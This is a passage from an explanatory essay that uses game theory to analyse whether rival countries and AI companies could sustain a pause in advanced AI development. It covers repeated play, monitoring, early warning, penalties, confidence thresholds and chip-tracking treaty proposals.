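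Wording also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91 percent of the time on average. A leader who asks an AI for advice may therefore get a different answer depending on whether the question describes people who could die or gives only a table of payoffs.

Promises to cooperate could also do harm. In the chicken scenarios, mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent when the two sides could exchange non-binding messages, and to 38 percent when they could make contracts. When told that the other side would swerve, a model often drove straight. These results come from hypothetical choices by models that are now outdated, but they illustrate why a promise to hold back can be dangerous in chicken even though it would be reassuring in a stag hunt.

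The way the scenarios were built is relevant to the AI race. An AI model first matched the catalogue's risks to six standard games. It judged that 604 of the risks involved a strategic conflict or a coordination problem, and each of those could fit three of the games on average. The game became easy to recognize only after the model had written a ranking of outcomes into each story. Two people then read 30 of the stories without seeing any numbers and agreed on the game in 26.

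## What each game implies for a stable pause

The same treaty would need different support in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even if it trusts the other completely. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat, but either may back out because it expects the other to. In chicken, a side that catches its rival cheating may let the rival win.

### Making a promise worth keeping

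A promise alone changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whether or not its rival keeps its own promise. In the running model, when the risk is 5 percent however many sides race, racing alone is worth 0.50 and a mutual pause is worth 0. A penalty of more than 0.50 for anyone who races, through lost trade or lost access to chips, makes racing alone worse than a mutual pause and turns the game into a stag hunt. If the penalty is above 0.95, a player does better to pause even against a rival that races, and the game is harmony.

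Repeated play is the other classic remedy. A player using the "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until its rival cheats, then never cooperates again. The cheat gains T − R in one round but gets P instead of R in every later round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people and AI systems in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, uses the standard result that this threat works if the chance of another round is at least:

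(T − R) / (T − P)

The fraction was 35 percent with the study's payoffs, and the chance of another round was 80 percent, so the threat could sustain cooperation. Mutual defection was also an equilibrium, as it always is in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The fraction is 0.50/0.95, or about 53 percent, with the running model's payoffs at a 5 percent risk.

### RAND's repeated rounds

Abraham and colleagues adapted this idea to a technology that arrives once and ends the game. In each round, two countries choose between the baseline pace and the accelerated one. With probability p, AGI doesn't arrive, so both collect an interim return on their AI work and play again. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, and they get the payoffs of the one-shot model. Here p is not the risk of disaster, and D is not the value of a disaster. The table shows one country's interim return.

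| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps to the baseline | C | E |
| The country accelerates | F | D |

Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Both staying at the baseline is then an equilibrium if:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the earlier example, with A at 100, B at 20, x at 0.3 and c at 10, a country gained 6 by accelerating alone. If p is 0.9, a country must therefore earn at least 0.67 more per round under the baseline than it would by accelerating alone. That seems unlikely, since faster development usually means better products to sell.

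The countries can do better if they respond to each other. Under a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Rearranged, the condition for cooperation is:

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition reduces to c > (1 − p) × 16. A cheat benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round, but the race it has started will lower its payoff by c whenever AGI arrives. With c at 10, the agreement holds as long as p is above 0.375. This is the same threshold as before, since (T − R)/(T − P) is 6/16.

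Interim returns can outweigh all of this when AGI is far off. At a p of 0.9, the countries collect nine rounds of returns on average before AGI arrives. If accelerating earned a country one more unit per round, whatever its rival did, the left side of the condition would fall from 10 to 1 while the right side stayed at 1.6. The agreement would then fail, even though one unit is tiny compared with the 80-unit gap between winning and losing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when AGI is distant enough, cooperation can last as long as C is greater than D. Ordinary profits could therefore end a slowdown years before anyone is close to winning.

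### When the prize ends the game

People who think a pause is impossible reply that repeated play can't help, because the first country to reach superintelligence may never have to play another round. As Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a nuclear attacker has to fear a second strike, but the winner of this race might not. A country could also make the winning move in secret.

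The objection also reveals a weakness in RAND's model, which keeps p the same in every round. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that progress could change p. In the example, once AGI has more than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving in the current round, the threat of later punishment no longer deters. If both countries know when that point will come, each expects a race then regardless of what it does beforehand. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

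The best reply is that punishment has to come after the breach but before the prize. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, accepts that a breach is final if nobody answers it in time, and asks how good the monitoring must be. If the other country catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both get P. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of this reaches (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before. In the example, where T is 3.2, R is 2.5, P is 1.0 and S is 0.6, that chance is 32 percent.

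If monitoring catches 32 percent of breaches in time, the other 68 percent would still succeed. Monitoring this weak deters a government that weighs the risks correctly but offers little protection against one that is reckless or miscalculates. By Gan's formulas, catching 90 percent of breaches in time would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

Monitoring also has to improve as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power and a secret programme launched later would move faster. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If it launched a secret programme one year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7. Once catching up takes less than about 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring in the example costs more than the pause is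 worth.

| Change to the example | The pause can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these periods. The model's costs and payoffs are invented, so its dates aren't forecasts, but a shrinking response time is a real problem for any pause that lets computing power grow. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay constant at more than 12 months. Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months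 behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Gan's figures may exaggerate the danger because they count being overtaken during the pause as defeat. A leader that waited out a full three-year pause while the follower cheated from the first day would still reach the end of the race first, because it has far more computing power. The follower's cheating is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to win.

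So the objection shows that a pause in a prisoner's dilemma depends on response time, not that a pause is impossible. If a method of self-improvement let a cheat win within a few weeks, the other side could have too little time to respond. Even with good monitoring, mutual racing remains a second equilibrium, so a well-monitored prisoner's dilemma works like a stag hunt.

### How much confidence a stag hunt needs

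In a stag hunt, a pause needs no punishment. If each side is confident enough that the other will hold back, neither gains by racing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. (By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable.)

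If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth qR + (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Pausing is better when q is above the confidence threshold:

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A player loses P − S by pausing when its rival races, and R − T by racing when its rival would have paused. In the running model with equal risks, where p is the risk of disaster, P − S is 1 − p and R − T is 10p − 1, so the threshold is (1 − p)/(9p). At a risk of 10 percent, where the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt, the threshold is 100 percent. It falls to 63 percent at a risk of 15 percent, 44 percent at 20 percent and 11 percent at 50 percent.

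A pause just past the crossover is therefore a fragile equilibrium. Suppose each side is 95 percent confident that the other is complying, and then one learns that its rival is using more electricity than it can explain. If a cheating rival is five times as likely as an honest one to show this discrepancy, confidence drops to 79 percent. At a risk of 12 percent, the pause requires 81 percent confidence, so it collapses, even though the electricity may be going to something harmless like a new steelworks. At a risk of 20 percent, the pause survives easily.

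Game theorists call a choice "risk-dominant" if it is better against a rival who is equally likely to race or pause. Pausing is risk-dominant when the threshold is below 50 percent, which in the running model means a risk above about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, both players would do better if both paused, but a player with no idea what its rival will do should race.

In a stag hunt, a country that makes the choice it could regret least will race only where the danger is fairly low, because this rule always picks the risk-dominant choice. Some opponents of a pause argue for the rule on the grounds that nobody can put a number on the chance of secret cheating, and they think it favours racing. At a 20 percent risk it favours pausing, because a country that races when its rival would have paused does 1.00 worse than it could have done, while one that pauses when its rival races does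 0.80 worse.

### What verification adds

Inspection can make a pause more stable by reassuring each side about the other. Suppose a country is 70 percent sure that its rival is complying, and inspectors would catch a cheat half the time and never accuse an honest country. If they find nothing, the country's confidence rises to 82 percent, which is just enough for it to keep pausing at a risk of 12 percent. If they would catch a cheat 80 percent of the time, its confidence rises to 92 percent.

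Inspection can also give a country time to respond. Katzke and Futerman write that verification, unlike a binding commitment, doesn't change the payoffs, but early warning does. A country that learns of a breach in time can join an even race and get P instead of S. The cheat then gets P instead of T. In the running model with equal risks, early warning multiplies the confidence threshold by the chance that the warning fails. The table assumes both sides have the same chance of early warning.

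| Risk of disaster | No early warning | 50% chance of early warning | 90% chance of early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough | 21% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 15% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 6% | 1% |

If the risk is 5 percent, the rivals start in a prisoner's dilemma. A 90 percent chance of early warning turns it into a stag hunt in which they need little trust to cooperate.

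Countries rarely agree to inspection, despite its usefulness. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a country could always dispel that fear by opening its territory. In their model, some deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a country was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of openness reveals enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned.

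In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers' most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

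The severity of the trade-off for AI would depend on what a treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, which requires inspecting a few large plants, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs, work that a country could do at any of many military bases. A limit on giant training runs resembles the first ban because such runs need large data centres, while a limit on research into better algorithms resembles the second.

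Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would avoid both problems, because it would need the very largest data centres and countries could keep their military AI elsewhere. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

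They are probably too optimistic about self-improvement. A company could run AI researchers on the same chips that serve its customers. To an inspector, research that makes AI safer may look much like research that makes it more capable. Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic's delay in 2026 was real. Inspection is also riskier for the leader than for a secret military site, because an inspector who copied the leader's methods could wipe out its lead.

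*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that powerful states will try to evade the rules. It focuses on limiting the computing power used in training, because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to verify it directly. These limits make inspection more practical, but a treaty based on them would miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power.

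For companies, an outside evaluator working inside the laboratory could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether the company is keeping to the agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, hidden progress can break a safe pace, but not when the danger is high enough.

Better monitoring can occasionally do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection means that a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, while a larger improvement restores it.

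### Why chicken is hard to stabilize

In chicken, both players are tempted to break a mutual pause. In the running model, with a 5 percent risk if one side races and 25 percent if both do, a player gains 0.50 by racing while the other pauses. Even if the rival detects this, it does better to keep pausing (−1.40) than to race too (−2.25). Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, however early it detects the breach.

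Gan finds the same problem when the danger is very high. If a race begun at the start of the pause carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breach. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. But the time available to respond keeps shrinking, so at the usual monitoring cost the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

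If neither player can establish that it will be the one to race, both may choose unpredictably. Let r be the chance that each races. A player is indifferent between its two choices when the expected gain from racing against a pausing rival equals the expected loss from colliding with a racing one:

(1 − r)(T − R) = r(S − P)

Here T − R is 0.50 and S − P is 0.85, so r is 0.50/1.35, or 37 percent. Both players pause about 40 percent of the time, one races 47 percent of the time and both race 14 percent of the time. The total chance of disaster is 0.47 × 5 percent plus 0.14 × 25 percent, or about 5.8 percent, and each player's expected payoff is −0.52.

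Tossing a coin to decide who races would be slightly better for both players. Each would expect −0.45, and the chance of disaster would be 5 percent. In the mixed equilibrium, disaster becomes less likely when it is more dangerous for both to race. If the risk with two racers were 40 percent instead of 25, each would race only 19 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 2.9 percent. This depends on both players judging the danger correctly and adjusting their behaviour to it, which nobody should count on when a mistake could do so much harm.

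A mutual pause can still hold if a breach brings some penalty besides the rival's own racing. A penalty above 0.50 is enough, provided the players can't escape it. The rivals could also bargain. The player that expects to give way would make any concession that lowered its payoff by less than 1.40, and the other would stop for any concession that raised its payoff by more than 0.50, as long as the concession ended when the pause did. But the player that seemed readier to race would get the better deal, so both would have reason to look reckless before the talks began.

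### When nobody wants to cheat, or nobody wants to stop

In the harmony game, players who understand the danger pause without inspectors or penalties, so the main threat to a pause is a player who underestimates the danger. Laboratories can reduce that threat by publishing accident reports and test results, and by letting outsiders check them.

In harmony or a stag hunt, a pause that makes AI safer may give the rivals a reason to start racing again. Suppose they begin with a shared risk of 20 percent and use the pause for safety research. As the risk falls to 15 and then 10 percent, the confidence threshold rises from 44 to 63 and then 100 percent. Below 10 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they both start racing at a risk of 5 percent, each expects a payoff of −0.45, compared with 0 if they had continued the pause. An agreement therefore needs terms for ending the pause, such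 as a joint restart at a pace that inspectors can check. Gan's matched safety research avoids this problem because it lowers the risk only while both countries comply.

In a deadlock, neither side wants a pause. A government might sign a pause agreement for appearances, but both sides would keep racing, and inspectors could only confirm this. The two sides could still agree on measures that made the race safer for both, such as sharing safety research.

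Some apparent deadlocks may come from looking only one step ahead. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, each round was a deadlock, but at the higher levels of risk both players did much better over the whole race if they always played Safe. Two governments that see no reason to stop before the next model might see one if they assessed the entire path to superintelligence together.

### Measures that help in several games

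Nobody knows for certain which game the rivals are in, and the game may change, so a measure that works in several games is more useful than one that works perfectly in only one. The table compares three measures in the running model. The penalty applies to anyone who races, and the bonus goes to both sides while both pause. The penalty and bonus are each 0.55, slightly more than a lone racer gains at a 5 percent risk. The percentages in the table are confidence thresholds.

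| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | Stag hunt (20% risk) | Chicken (5% with one racer, 25% with two) | Deadlock (2% risk, losing worth −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Racing is dominant | 44% | One side races | Racing is dominant |
| 90% chance of early warning | Stag hunt, 21% | 4% | No change | No change |
| Penalty for racing | Stag hunt, 89% | 14% | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma |
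| Bonus for a mutual pause | Stag hunt, 95% | 34% | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma |

Early warning is by far the best measure in the first two games but has no effect in chicken, where a penalty or a bonus helps most. The measures also reinforce each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, early warning and the penalty together lower the threshold to about 4 percent. Players in a deadlock would refuse to set up a penalty, but they might accept a bonus from someone else.

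The bonus could be medicines and other benefits of safer AI, shared only with countries that keep the pause. This condition is essential because an unconditional promise to share the winnings with the loser would help in a stag hunt by lowering the stakes, but it would also make a race less frightening. In the prisoner's dilemma above, changing the value of losing from −1 to 0 raises the payoff of a mutual race from −0.45 to just above zero. The game then becomes a deadlock, in which neither side wants the pause.

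If a few companies supply most of the advanced chips, rivals can punish a cheat by cutting off its supply, without racing themselves, so the penalty could work even in chicken. Tracking chips also gives early warning, and slowing their production keeps response times from shrinking so fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather chips at monitored sites, track their production and use, and ban training runs above a set size. It would start with information-sharing and better communication and add the binding limits later. Starting this way would do little harm even if the rivals turn out to be in a deadlock, and in a stag hunt it may build much of the confidence that the later limits depend on.
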